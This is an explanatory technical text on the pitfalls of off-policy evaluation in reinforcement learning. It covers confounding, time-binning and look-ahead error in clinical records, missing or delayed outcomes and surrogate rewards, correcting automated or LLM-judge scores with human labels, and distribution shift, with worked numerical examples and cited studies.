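Uehara and colleagues tested the method on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with random errors added to all four sensor readings. They used 1,000 episodes of 100 steps and repeated the experiment 100 times. Their estimates had a lower mean squared error than those from importance sampling or from a similar method that treated the noisy readings as the true state. The method would not correct the severity example, though, because the doctors in that example acted on information that the records omit.

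### Recording more, or randomising some decisions

Hospitals can avoid some of these assumptions by changing what they record. Before the outcome is known, a doctor could note how ill the patient looks and why they chose the treatment. In the severity example, a reliable severity score would remove the bias, but the estimate would be noisier because the 100 treated mild patients would each have a weight of 10. The effective sample size would fall from 1,000 treated patients to 360. If doctors treated every severe case, even a perfect record of severity couldn't show how such patients would do without treatment.

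Software that makes decisions can record the probability of each action. Bennett and Kallus cite work by Chandak and colleagues showing that this allows off-policy evaluation even under very general confounding. In the severity example, suppose the records omit severity but show whether each treated patient had a 90% or a 10% chance of treatment. Importance sampling can then use those probabilities to reach the correct estimate of 77.5% without knowing severity.

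Doctors can't report such probabilities reliably, but a hospital could randomise some decisions when doctors consider both options acceptable. Suppose the hospital in the severity example did this for a random 5% of its patients, giving each a 50% chance of treatment. Among 2,000 patients, 50 would be randomised to treatment and 50 to no treatment. The expected difference in survival would be the true 12.5 points in favour of treatment, with a standard error of about 9 points. The ordinary records would give a difference of 21.5 points against treatment, with a standard error of only 2. With 20,000 patients, the standard error from the randomised decisions would fall to about 3 points, but the ordinary records would still wrongly suggest that treatment reduces survival.

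## Records that misstate when things happened

An evaluation can be misleading even when the hospital records every relevant variable, if the processed data put events in the wrong order. Nurses and doctors take measurements and change doses at irregular times, but most reinforcement learning methods are designed for one state and one action at regular steps. Researchers therefore divide each patient's stay into windows of equal length, which is called binning. They summarise the measurements in each window as the state, usually by averaging, and the treatments as the action.

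Sepsis studies usually use four-hour windows, as Komorowski and colleagues did. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* lists 13 studies, of which ten used four-hour windows, two used one-hour windows and one used both. Binning is also common in other areas of medicine. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed had resampled their data to regular intervals. Of the other seven, three already had regular data, three treated irregular visits as equal steps, and only one modelled the actual time between decisions.

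### When the state includes the effect of the treatment

Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure averages 75 between 04:00 and 08:00 and then drops. The next window contains these events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:00 | Blood pressure 58 |
| 09:00 | Blood pressure 50 |
| 09:15 | Doctor starts a vasopressor |
| 10:00 | Blood pressure 66 |
| 11:00 | Blood pressure 70 |

The simplest method pairs each window's measurements with the treatment given in the same window. Here, the average from 08:00 to 12:00 is 61, so the processed data show a doctor giving a vasopressor to a patient with a blood pressure of 61. But the readings available to the doctor at 09:15 averaged 54. Two of the window's four readings came after the drug and reflect its effect. Including information from after the decision in the state is called look-ahead error.

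Look-ahead error can make a useless policy appear to save lives. Suppose 200 patients have the same readings up to 09:00. Half are robust, and 80% of them survive. The other half are frail, and 40% of them survive. Doctors give the drug to half of each group at random. The drug doesn't affect survival, but it raises blood pressure in the robust patients who receive it, so their average for the window becomes 61. Everyone else averages 54.

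| Window average | Treated | Survivors among treated | Untreated | Survivors among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 50 | 40 | 0 | – |
| 54 | 50 | 20 | 100 | 60 |

One possible policy gives the drug at 61 and withholds it at 54. In the processed data, 80% of the 50 patients at 61 survive with treatment, and 60% of those at 54 survive without it. Fitted Q-evaluation therefore estimates overall survival at (50 × 0.8 + 150 × 0.6) / 200 = 65%. Importance sampling gives the same estimate if the evaluator estimates the doctors' probabilities from these records. But no policy can achieve more than 60%, because the drug doesn't affect survival. In use, this policy would treat nobody, because every patient's average is 54 when the decision is due.

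Schulam warned in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (2018) that binning logged data could bias models learned for decision-making, and described the bias as a form of confounding. Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo examined the effects of misaligned timing in reinforcement learning for sepsis in *Off by a beat* (2026).

### Moving the measurements back one window

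One remedy is to pair the treatment in each window with the measurements from the window before. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* uses this method and credits it to Tang and colleagues. This alignment removes the look-ahead error because every measurement in the state comes from before the treatment. A hospital could also run the resulting policy by calculating the summary at 08:00 and using it to choose the treatment for the next four hours.

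However, the shift can introduce a different error. In the timeline, it pairs the vasopressor with the earlier window's average blood pressure of 75. The fall to 50 that prompted the treatment appears in the next state, which averages 61. The processed data therefore show a doctor giving a vasopressor to a patient with a blood pressure of 75, which then fell by 14 points. The 09:00 reading has become a confounder, even though the hospital measured it, because the processing placed it after the treatment decision.

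Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients who received continuous insulin infusions. They found 39,342 pairs in which a high glucose reading was followed within four hours by an increase in insulin, and 2,049 in which a low reading was followed by a reduction or a stop. In over 70% of cases, the reading and the adjustment fell into the same window, so the shifted alignment reversed their order. The share was high even with one-hour windows and rose with longer ones.

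This is to be expected, given how quickly staff respond. The median delay between a high reading and an increase in insulin was 14 minutes. If the reading is equally likely to occur at any point in a one-hour window, an adjustment 14 minutes later has a 77% chance of falling in the same window. For a four-hour window, the chance is 94%. The researchers identified the pairs by their order and direction, so some of the adjustments may have had other causes. Even so, most decisions that respond to a new reading will be misplaced if staff respond within minutes and the windows last hours.

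Averaging the readings in each time bin also loses information. A dangerously low glucose of 3.0 mmol/L and a later reading of 9.0 average to 6.0, which looks normal. Frost and colleagues found that binning hid a significant number of high and low episodes this way and merged separate insulin adjustments into what looked like a single decision.

### A simulated trial with a known answer

Hospital records can show that binning changes the order of events, but not how wrong the resulting estimate is. Frost and colleagues therefore ran a trial in a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. They could estimate each policy's value from processed data and then run the policy to see how it actually performed.

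The trial used 30 virtual patients, of whom ten were adults, ten were adolescents and ten were children. The researchers used 18 for training, six to choose when to stop training, and six for the final test. Each episode lasted up to 48 hours and ended early if glucose became extremely low or high. The simulator moved forward in ten-minute steps, but the researchers modified it so that each insulin decision stayed in force for a random period between ten minutes and two hours.

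A partly trained agent stood in for a competent but imperfect clinician and generated ten million steps of data. The researchers kept one copy with the original timing and made three others. In the ten-minute version, they treated each step as a new decision, so a dose held for an hour became six identical decisions. In the two-hour and four-hour versions, they averaged the data over windows and used the shifted alignment.

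They trained each of three algorithms 50 times on each version of the dataset. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded decisions, while implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning are designed to improve on those decisions while staying close to actions found in the data. They then ran the resulting policies on the six test patients and compared the results with those of the simulated clinician.

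| Training data | Performance when run | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Original timing | Both Q-learning methods well above the clinician | Fairly accurate |
| Ten-minute steps | Modest improvement, with implicit Q-learning only | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour windows | No improvement on the clinician | Much too high |
| Four-hour windows | All three algorithms worse than the clinician | Much too high |

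Policies trained on data binned into four-hour windows performed up to 60% worse than those trained on data with the original timing. Fitted Q-evaluation on the binned data estimated returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. A hospital with only the binned records would have estimated a large improvement where the simulator showed no improvement or even harm.

The ten-minute version shows that an accurate evaluation doesn't guarantee a good policy. It preserved the order of events, so the estimates were fairly accurate, but the policies trained on it relied on being able to change the dose every ten minutes. When a dose stayed in force for two hours, it could do harm. The policies also did worse than expected even when they could adjust the dose every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that making more decisions created more chances for errors to compound.

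The size of these effects may be different in sepsis. Decisions in the simulator lasted 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour window merged between three and four of them, while doctors may change some treatments less often. The intervals were also random, whereas real staff tend to act sooner when a patient gets worse. Policies trained on four-hour windows had to make decisions at least every two hours in the test, and some of their poor performance may come from having to decide more often than in training. The trial doesn't separate the effect of this change from those of reversed order, averaging and merged decisions.

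### Why held-out patients do not expose the error

Testing a policy on held-out patients doesn't detect a processing error, because their records were processed the same way and contain the same false pattern. In the example with 200 patients, testing on another 200, or even 200,000, would again give an estimate of 65%.

Frost and colleagues, for example, trained the evaluation model on data from the training patients, then averaged its predictions over the starting states of patients outside the training set. The estimates for binned data were still far too high, because the new patients supplied only starting states and the model had learned what happens next from binned trajectories.

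More records don't help when processing has removed information the evaluation needs. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove an exact condition for single decisions. When processing merges different patient histories into one record, a policy's value is guaranteed to be recoverable only if all the histories in each merged record have the same importance weight for each action. If the weights differ, two populations can produce identical processed data even though the policy has a different value in each.

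Lee and colleagues illustrate the loss with HeartSteps, a study in which a phone app suggested physical activity. A later version of the study used a threshold of 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes, so they asked whether binned step counts would still show which side of the threshold a person was on. They used 6,590 moments that had both minute-by-minute counts and a recorded 40-minute total.

The answer was unclear for 6.4% to 6.9% of those moments with five-minute bins and for 33% to 51% with 30-minute bins, depending on where the bins started. An evaluator couldn't tell what a policy based on the threshold would have done at the unclear moments, however many there were. Adding back the 40-minute total resolved every case. Keeping the quantity that a policy depends on can therefore be more useful than making all the bins shorter.

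### Shorter steps or the original timing

Shorter windows reduce the averaging and leave fewer readings and responses in the same window. But they increase the number of decisions in each episode, which makes importance sampling noisier. An 80-hour stay has 20 four-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps. If doctor and policy agree at 90% of steps, they match throughout 12% of episodes with four-hour steps, but only 0.02% with one-hour steps. Agreement may be higher with one-hour steps, because doses often stay the same from one hour to the next, but it would have to reach 97.4% per step to keep the share of matching episodes at 12%.

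*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours in 18,377 intensive-care stays, about 2,750 of which were in the test set. It used the shifted alignment throughout. The reward was 100 for survival and zero for death, and the doctors' policy had a value of 94.09. The table gives the results of one of the two training methods for policies trained and tested at the same step size.

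| Step | Estimated value (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5 to 97.9) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 95.2 (92.6 to 97.1) | 81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 (92.5 to 96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 94.1 (92.0 to 95.7) | 306 |

The estimates rise as the steps get shorter, but the effective sample size falls and every interval includes the doctors' value. The researchers also set the minimum effective sample size for choosing policies by hand, and set it lower for shorter steps. These figures therefore don't show that shorter steps produce better treatment.

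The researchers also tested each policy on data with other step sizes. To test a one-hour policy on four-hour data, they had to repeat its first action for all four hours, because the data contained no intermediate states. Such a test can't show the benefit of reacting every hour. When training used a fixed model of the doctors' behaviour, they judged policies with one-hour and two-hour steps the most stable and effective across all the comparisons. When training learned that model alongside the policy, no step size was consistently best. Unlike Frost and colleagues, they had no true values to check these results against.

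Frost and colleagues instead recommend keeping the original times of decisions. The framework for this is the semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions can vary. Fitted Q-evaluation then uses the equation

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ^Δ Q(s′, π(s′))]

Here Δ is the time until the next decision and r is the discounted reward collected in the meantime. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the value at a decision three hours later is multiplied by 0.99³, or about 0.97. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* describes how to adapt almost any offline value-learning method to this framework.

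Keeping the original timing gave the best results in the simulated trial, but the simulator also recorded which steps were new decisions. Hospital records usually show when a doctor changed a dose, but may contain nothing when a doctor examined the patient and decided not to change it. If researchers count only the changes, they omit decisions to wait, which are often the ones a new policy would make differently. They also need to specify what will trigger the policy's decisions in use, because a policy that runs every hour will run in different situations from those in which a nurse calls a doctor to a deteriorating patient.

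### Replaying raw records through both pipelines

A team can test for look-ahead error without knowing the policy's true value. It runs the raw records of some past patients through the software that prepared the evaluation data. It then runs the same records through the software that will supply the policy's inputs in deployment, releasing each entry only when it originally became available. Both programs should give the policy the same input at every decision.

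In the blood-pressure example, the evaluation software would produce a state of 61 for the decision at 09:15. The live software would produce 54, because the later readings wouldn't exist yet. A team that hasn't built the live software can run a simpler version of this check by deleting everything after the decision and preparing the data again. If the state changes, the evaluation used information from the future.

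The replay needs both the time each result refers to and the time it became available. A laboratory may receive a blood sample at 08:00 and report the result at 09:30. If the database stores the result under 08:00, the replay would give it to a policy evaluated at 09:00, half an hour before any doctor could have had it.

Timing differences of less than a minute can matter. In a check similar to a replay, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the recorded 40-minute step totals from the minute-by-minute counts. When they rounded each timestamp down to the minute, they reproduced 99.71% of the totals exactly and put every moment on the correct side of the 150-step threshold. When they used the exact timestamps, 86 of the 6,590 moments switched sides. At each of those moments, the rounding rule would have changed the input to a policy based on that threshold.

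The team should also replay the actions, checking when each dose begins and how long it lasts. In the simulated trial, this would have revealed that the policies were trained on four-hour doses but used in a setting where decisions came at least every two hours.

Matching inputs don't rule out every timing error. With the shifted alignment, both pipelines would give the policy the earlier average of 75, so the replay would show no difference, even though the doctor's decision would depend on the reading of 50 that the state omits. To find such cases, the team can list the last measurements before each change of treatment and check whether the state includes them. Neither check detects an event that staff entered under the wrong time, unless another source, such as an infusion pump's log, shows when it happened.

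## Outcomes that are missing, late or measured by proxy

Even when the records contain every relevant variable in the right order, an evaluator needs the ground truth for each episode, which is the outcome someone actually cares about, correctly measured. Outside a simulator, ground truth can be scarce for four reasons.

The outcome may arrive late. Tests of how charging methods affect battery lifetime used to take 500 days. Predicting lifetime from early data cut this to 16 days, according to *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024).

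An outcome may exist for only some episodes. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, asked seven users of a health-coaching chatbot to rate its replies and received ratings for 280 of 350 turns.

An outcome may take too much work to judge every time. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how well patients' intensive care stays had gone, including complications and recovery as well as survival. A language model scored the discharge summaries from 1 to 5, and the final dataset had 25,370 stays. Three clinicians reviewed only 150 summaries.

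A proxy may also replace the outcome of interest. Lee and colleagues describe an online marketplace that sends push notifications. It wanted conversions, such as purchases or bookings, within 30 days, but it trained its policy on a signal from the same day.

### When missing outcomes cause bias

Suppose a hospital phones 2,000 patients three months after discharge to ask whether they have recovered. Before discharge, half did well on a walking test and half did badly. Of those who did well, 80% recover, compared with 50% of the others, so the true recovery rate is 65%.

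If the good walkers are often at work, the hospital may reach only 40% of them but 80% of the poor walkers. Among the 1,200 patients it reaches, 60% have recovered, which is lower than the rate for all 2,000. The patients it reaches in each group are typical of that group, so the evaluator can calculate the two recovery rates separately, average them over all 2,000 patients, and get 65%. Statisticians call this ignorable missingness, because the recorded variables fully explain who is missing.

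Now suppose the hospital reaches 80% of the patients who have recovered and 40% of those who haven't, whatever their test result.

| Walking test | Patients | Reached and recovered | Reached, not recovered | Apparent recovery | True recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,000 | 640 | 80 | 89% | 80% |
| Poor | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 67% | 50% |

Separating the groups no longer helps. Both rates are too high, and their average is 78%.

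Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* for sequences of decisions in which anyone who drops out stays out. They studied a method similar to fitted Q-evaluation. If the recorded history explains the dropout, the method's estimate from the observed steps alone can still approach the true value as the data grow. If dropout also depends on the next state or reward, the estimate can be biased. As with confounding, analysts can't tell from the data which case applies, so they need to know why people leave the records.

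### Weighting for dropout, and what it assumes

Wang and colleagues' correction weights each observed step by 1 divided by the probability of observing it. In the phone survey, each recovered patient the hospital reached would count as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, and each reached patient who had not recovered would count as 1/0.4 = 2.5. The 1,040 recovered patients reached would then represent 1,300 of the 2,000 patients, which is the correct 65%.

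The evaluator doesn't know these probabilities, however, because they depend on outcomes that are missing. To estimate them, the method needs a "shadow variable". This has to be related to the outcome, but unrelated to who is missing once the outcome and the other recorded information are known. The walking test meets both conditions here. If x is the weight for a recovered patient and y the weight for the others, the weighted patients in each group must add up to 1,000:

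640x + 80y = 1,000

400x + 200y = 1,000

The only solution is x = 1.25 and y = 2.5, so the evaluator can find the right weights without reaching anyone else. If the test were unrelated to recovery, the two equations would be identical and many pairs of weights would satisfy them.

The estimate is sensitive to the other condition. If good walkers were a tenth less likely to answer than poor walkers with the same outcome, the equations would give a recovery rate of 72%. The evaluator also has to choose a suitable model of dropout, and every kind of patient must have some chance of staying in the records.

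Wang and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation where higher rewards made dropout more likely. Without it, 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 500 episodes and 82% with 1,000. More data made coverage worse because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. With the correction, coverage was between 93% and 98%.

They also applied it to sepsis records, in which about 72% of patients lacked complete data for the 48 hours, mostly because they had left intensive care early. The shadow variable was the patient's previous consciousness score. For the policy with the highest estimate, the correction raised that estimate only from 5.00 to 5.12, with a standard error of about 0.6. Nobody knows the policy's true value or the reasons for dropout, so this result doesn't show whether the correction worked.

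To test the correction against a known answer, the researchers took 4,490 complete patient records and deleted parts of them according to a rule they had written. One policy had an estimated value of 2.09 on the complete data, 1.40 on the incomplete data and 2.15 after correction. The correction removed nearly all the bias, but the corrected estimate had a standard error of 0.80, compared with 0.47 for the complete data. The test also favoured the correction, because the deletion rule used much the same variables as the dropout model.

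The correction estimates what the records would have shown if nobody had dropped out. This makes sense for a patient who goes home early, but a patient who dies has no later blood pressure or consciousness score to estimate. Wang and colleagues set deaths aside because few patients died within the 48 hours. Over a longer period, an evaluator would have to count death as an outcome.

Ozolcer and Bae used similar weights for the chatbot ratings, but predicted the chance of a rating from recorded features of the conversation and the user. These weights correct the estimate if, for example, people rate fewer replies late in a conversation, but not if annoyed users skip the rating for reasons the features don't capture.

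### When an early measurement can replace a late outcome

If the outcome is late but not missing, an evaluator can wait for it or use a surrogate, an earlier measurement that stands in for it. A common approach is to build a surrogate index. Researchers fit a model that predicts the late outcome from early measurements, using past records that contain both. They then run a short trial of the new policy, apply the model to the early measurements from the trial, and average the predictions to estimate the average late outcome under that policy.

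*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind this approach. The surrogacy assumption is that, once the early measurements are known, knowing which treatment a person received adds no information about the late outcome, so the treatment's whole effect must show up in those measurements. The comparability assumption is that the relationship between the early measurements and the late outcome is the same in the past records as in the new trial.

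Suppose 10% of people who opened a notification on the day it arrived bought something within a month, compared with 2% of those who didn't. If a new policy raises the share who open from 20% to 40%, the model predicts that the share who buy will rise from 3.6% to 5.2%. But the policy may have gained the extra opens through misleading wording, and those people may buy no more often than people who ignore the message. The share who buy would then stay at 3.6%, or fall if the wording also put off people who would have bought.

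Optimising the policy for a surrogate makes the surrogate more likely to fail. A learning algorithm that tries many messages and keeps those with the most opens will also keep those that get opens by misleading people. If past records contain few such messages, opens can predict purchases well in those records but poorly under the new policy.

A further problem is that a reinforcement learning policy may keep acting after the trial, and its later actions also affect the outcome. For example, *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* cites evidence that frequent health reminders can increase physical activity for a while but later reduce it or lead people to leave the programme, so a one-week trial would measure only the increase. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) notes that almost all research on surrogates instead concerns a single intervention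 followed by a wait.

### How often early and late results disagree

Online platforms have the most experience with late outcomes, since they run thousands of short experiments but care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants said effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, and thought published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting papers. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks agreed with the decision after two months in 95% of cases.

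Two months is still short, and an effect can grow or shrink a lot without changing sign. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

The workshop participants also agreed that reversals are more common in some areas, including content quality. Facebook removed several quality criteria, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts and other items and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison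 group's after three months.

These exceptions matter for reinforcement learning because rewarding a policy for clicks or watch time also rewards it for promoting clickbait. The Netflix figure comes from a particular set of product experiments, and agreement could be much lower for policies trained to maximise the short-term measure.

Participants generally preferred surrogates learned from past long-run experiments to those learned from ordinary records. In ordinary records, people with more free time may both click more today and stay longer, even if clicking doesn't make them stay. A 21-month experiment at Pandora let researchers compare estimates from ordinary records with the measured effects, and the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. But few platforms have run enough long experiments to learn a surrogate from them. A simpler option is the short-run effect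 on the same measure, such as the number of daily users after one week. Participants said that more elaborate surrogates often fail to beat it.

### Choosing a reward for delayed feedback

Lee and colleagues studied a marketplace that used a contextual bandit, an agent that makes one decision per episode based on information about the user. The bandit chose among about five versions of a push notification. Messages with a higher average same-day signal tended to have lower conversion, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. The signal had seemed a sensible reward because users with a stronger same-day signal were more likely to convert within 30 days. Measuring the signal over a longer period made the correlation across messages positive.

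With five messages, a correlation this negative would arise about 7% of the time if the two rankings were unrelated. The researchers treat it as a warning sign. They also built a synthetic example to show how a correlation across users can mislead. In it, the correlation between proxy and true outcome was +0.77 across users but −1.0 across messages, and a policy that maximised the proxy did 50% worse than one that chose at random.

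They therefore recommend comparing each action's average proxy value with its average outcome before training on a proxy. A clearly negative correlation is a reason to reject the proxy, but a positive one doesn't show that the proxy is safe to use. They tested this on an adapted version of the public dataset of forest types, using a classifier's confidence as the proxy and giving increasing weight to rare types. At one setting, the policy that maximised the proxy was already 27% less accurate than always choosing the most common type. Yet the correlation was still +0.32 across individual records, which stand in for users, and +0.21 across types.

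A good proxy must also be frequent enough to learn from. Lee and colleagues compared two rewards that favoured the same actions, one available for every event and the other for only 10% of them. Both led to the best policy when the agent trained on the whole dataset at once. When the agent learned event by event, the more frequent reward put it 50 percentage points ahead early on. Waiting for a better signal can also slow learning. In another simulation, an agent whose reward arrived after 14 days had not settled on a good policy within 60 days.

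The team later used its checks to choose the reward for a new test with five messages. A one-day reward would again have favoured messages that ranked in the middle or near the bottom after 25 days. The new policy had no measurable effect on overall business results. The researchers attribute this to the messages being about equally effective for most users who converted. The team didn't randomly assign users to policies trained on different rewards, so the test doesn't show that the choice of reward increased conversions.

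### Correcting cheap scores with a few trusted labels

When having people judge every episode costs too much, an evaluator can score all of them automatically and have people check a random sample. The automatic scores alone would give a precise but biased estimate. Suppose the scorer passes 90% of successful episodes and 30% of failed ones, rates that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses as an illustration. Policies that succeed 40% and 90% of the time would then score 54% and 84%, so the real gap of 50 percentage points would appear to be 30.

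Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, corrects the average score with the errors found in the sample. With N automatically scored episodes and n others that people have also labelled, the estimate is

V̂ = (average automatic score over N episodes) + (average of human label minus automatic score over n episodes)

Suppose the scorer passes 74% of 10,000 episodes. In a sample of 100, it passes 73 and people pass 69, so it scores 4 points too high on average, and the corrected estimate is 74 − 4 = 70%. The formula resembles the one for doubly robust estimation. The estimate is unbiased however poor the scorer is, provided that both sets of episodes come from the same population and the scorer's training data excluded the labels used to correct it.

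The approximate 95% interval extends either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the automatic scores / N)

For a policy with a 70% success rate, 100 human labels alone give an interval with a half-width of 1.96 × √(0.21/100), or about 9.0 points. An evaluator could add 10,000 automatic scores from a scorer that is wrong in 10% of cases, split evenly between failures it passes and successes it fails. The scorer's error is +1 or −1 in those cases and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.10. The half-width would then be 1.96 × √(0.10/100 + 0.21/10,000), or about 6.3 points. The evaluator would need about 206 human labels to get the same precision without the automatic scores.

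This gain shrinks as the scorer becomes less accurate and disappears at an error rate of about 21%. Above that rate, the correction adds more noise than the automatic scores remove. *PPI++* (2023) avoids most of this loss by multiplying the automatic scores by a factor chosen from the data, which is smaller when the scores are less accurate. The table uses the variance formulas in Chen, Guo and Li (2026), *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, for the same 100 labels and 10,000 scores.

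| Scorer's error rate | Half-width, plain method | Equivalent human labels | Half-width, tuned weight | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 points | 403 | 4.3 points | 432 |
| 10% | 6.3 | 206 | 5.9 | 235 |
| 20% | 8.8 | 104 | 7.7 | 137 |
| 30% | 10.8 | 70 | 8.6 | 109 |

More automatic scores would add little precision. Going from 10,000 to a million would reduce the tuned half-width for a 10% error rate from 5.9 to 5.8 points. As a rule of thumb, Chen and colleagues say that the scores can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a share equal to the scores' squared correlation with the truth. At a 10% error rate that share is 58%, so 42 labels with the scores can give the same precision as 100 labels without them.

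The method can still miss rare errors. If the scorer passes a dangerous failure that occurs in one episode in a hundred, a random sample of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no example. The labels can also be wrong when people see incomplete evidence. In Tan and colleagues' study, clinicians read the same discharge summaries as the language model, so both would probably miss a complication that a summary left out.

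Prediction-powered inference corrects the scores of episodes that took place, so it can't show how patients would have fared under an untried policy. *PERRY* (2025) argues for a different method for simulated episodes, because the software has to generate the episodes as well as their returns.

### Labels from an older policy

A team that has labelled 100 episodes of an old policy may want to reuse those labels to correct the scorer's results for a new policy, but the new policy may fail in ways that the scorer handles differently. Suppose the old policy scored 70% and the scorer's errors cancelled out, so the average correction was zero. A new robot policy succeeds only 60% of the time, but its failures often leave the gripper in the right place without the object. The scorer passes all the successes and 30% of the failures, for a score of 72%. Correcting with the old labels leaves the estimate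 at 72%, so the new policy appears better than the old one. Labels from the new policy would give an average correction of −12 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this problem in language models that grade other models' answers. One common correction uses the share of correct answers that the grader passes (its sensitivity) and the share of wrong answers that it fails (its specificity). It subtracts the rate at which the grader passes wrong answers from the raw score, then divides by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For the scorer with a raw score of 54%, this gives (0.54 − 0.30)/0.60, or 40%, which is the correct rate. But dividing by J also magnifies any error in the rates. A three-point error becomes five points if J is 0.6, and 30 points if J is 0.1.

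Fiedler compared two models' answers to biology questions from a standard test. With one grader, J was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. Correcting both models' scores with the grader's error rates on one model's answers could produce a confident result in favour of the worse model. In a simulation with J at 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, this shared correction was less accurate than the raw scores.

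These experiments graded written answers, but the same arithmetic applies to any policy scored automatically, including the software agents whose graders can be faulty. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing a correction between them. That requires fresh labels for every new policy, so sharing saves less labeling.

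## Conditions that change after the test

Even if every episode is labeled correctly, a test measures a policy's value only under the test conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the conditions in which the policy is used. The table separates four kinds of change by how much an evaluator can still learn from the old data.

| What changes | Example | What the old data can show |
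|---|---|---|
| The mix of situations | A hospital starts to admit more severe cases | The new value, if the evaluator knows the new mix and the data contain every situation in it |
| The dynamics, or how the world responds to an action | A robot's gripper wears out | The old response only, unless the change follows a pattern |
| The value or meaning of outcomes | A hospital decides to count days in intensive care as a cost | The new value, if the records contain each outcome and its definition has stayed the same |
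| The surroundings, in reaction to the policy | Rival shops respond to a pricing policy | Usually very little, because the data come from before the policy was in use |

A change in how outcomes are valued can be the easiest to correct for. If 80% of patients survive under a policy and the reward is 100 for survival and zero for death, the policy's value is 80. If the hospital then subtracts one point for each day in intensive care, and the average stay is ten days, the evaluator can calculate the new value of 70 without new patients. The calculation fails if the outcome itself has changed meaning, for example because doctors now diagnose sepsis earlier and in milder cases.

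### When only the mix changes

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of common situations and 50% of hard ones. If 10% of the test cases are hard, its success rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%. If 40% of the cases in use are hard, the same policy's rate falls to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%, even though it does as well as before in each type of situation.

An evaluator who knows the new mix can estimate the new success rate without running the policy again. The evaluator weights each test episode by its situation's share of the new mix divided by that situation's share of the old one. In a test of 1,000 episodes, the 900 common ones each get a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and the 100 hard ones each get 0.4/0.1, or 4. With 810 successes in common cases and 50 in hard ones, the estimate is (810 × 0.67 + 50 × 4) / 1,000, or about 74%.

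The new estimate is less precise because it relies heavily on only 100 hard episodes. The effective sample size falls from 1,000 to 500, and the standard error rises from about one percentage point to two. A team that expects more hard cases in use should therefore include more of them in the test.

The new mix of cases is often easy to measure. A hospital can count how many of its patients are severely ill before using a policy to treat any of them. If it can't, it can still calculate what share of hard cases would push the success rate below a chosen level. In this example, every extra ten percentage points of hard cases lower the success rate by four points, so the rate stays above 80% as long as fewer than a quarter of cases are hard.

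Reweighting doesn't work for situations the test never included. If 10% of the new cases involve a type of patient the old hospital never admitted, their weight would be 0.1 divided by zero. The policy might succeed in all of these cases or in none. If the other 90% resemble the test cases, where the policy succeeded 86% of the time, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 77.4% to 87.4%, and more episodes from the old hospital would not narrow this range.

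The categories also have to capture what makes a case hard. The agent might have succeeded on 70% of one half of the hard test cases and 30% of the other half. If all the hard cases it meets in use are like those in the second half, the true rate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%, but the reweighted estimate is still 74%.

### Moving between hospitals

*Transportability and Implementation Challenges* (2022) shows how much patients can differ between two hospitals. It studied the transfer of an early-warning score for sepsis, using data from UMC Utrecht, a Dutch university hospital, and MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from Boston. Among patients with sepsis, 31.3% in Utrecht had septic shock, compared with 23.3% in the Boston data. The time before shock began also differed significantly.

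If 60% of patients with septic shock and 90% of other sepsis patients survived under a treatment policy in both places, overall survival would be 83.0% with the Boston mix of patients and 80.6% with the Utrecht mix. The difference in mix alone would produce this gap of 2.4 points, which is as large as many of the benefits that researchers hope to find.

A hospital couldn't rely on this correction alone, because the study also found problems with the predictors and the clinical outcome. If two hospitals measure or record these differently, the software can receive different data for patients with the same illness. Some of the difference in septic shock may even come from the records and not the patients. The study concerned a score that predicts illness. A policy is a harder case because its value also depends on how patients respond to treatment.

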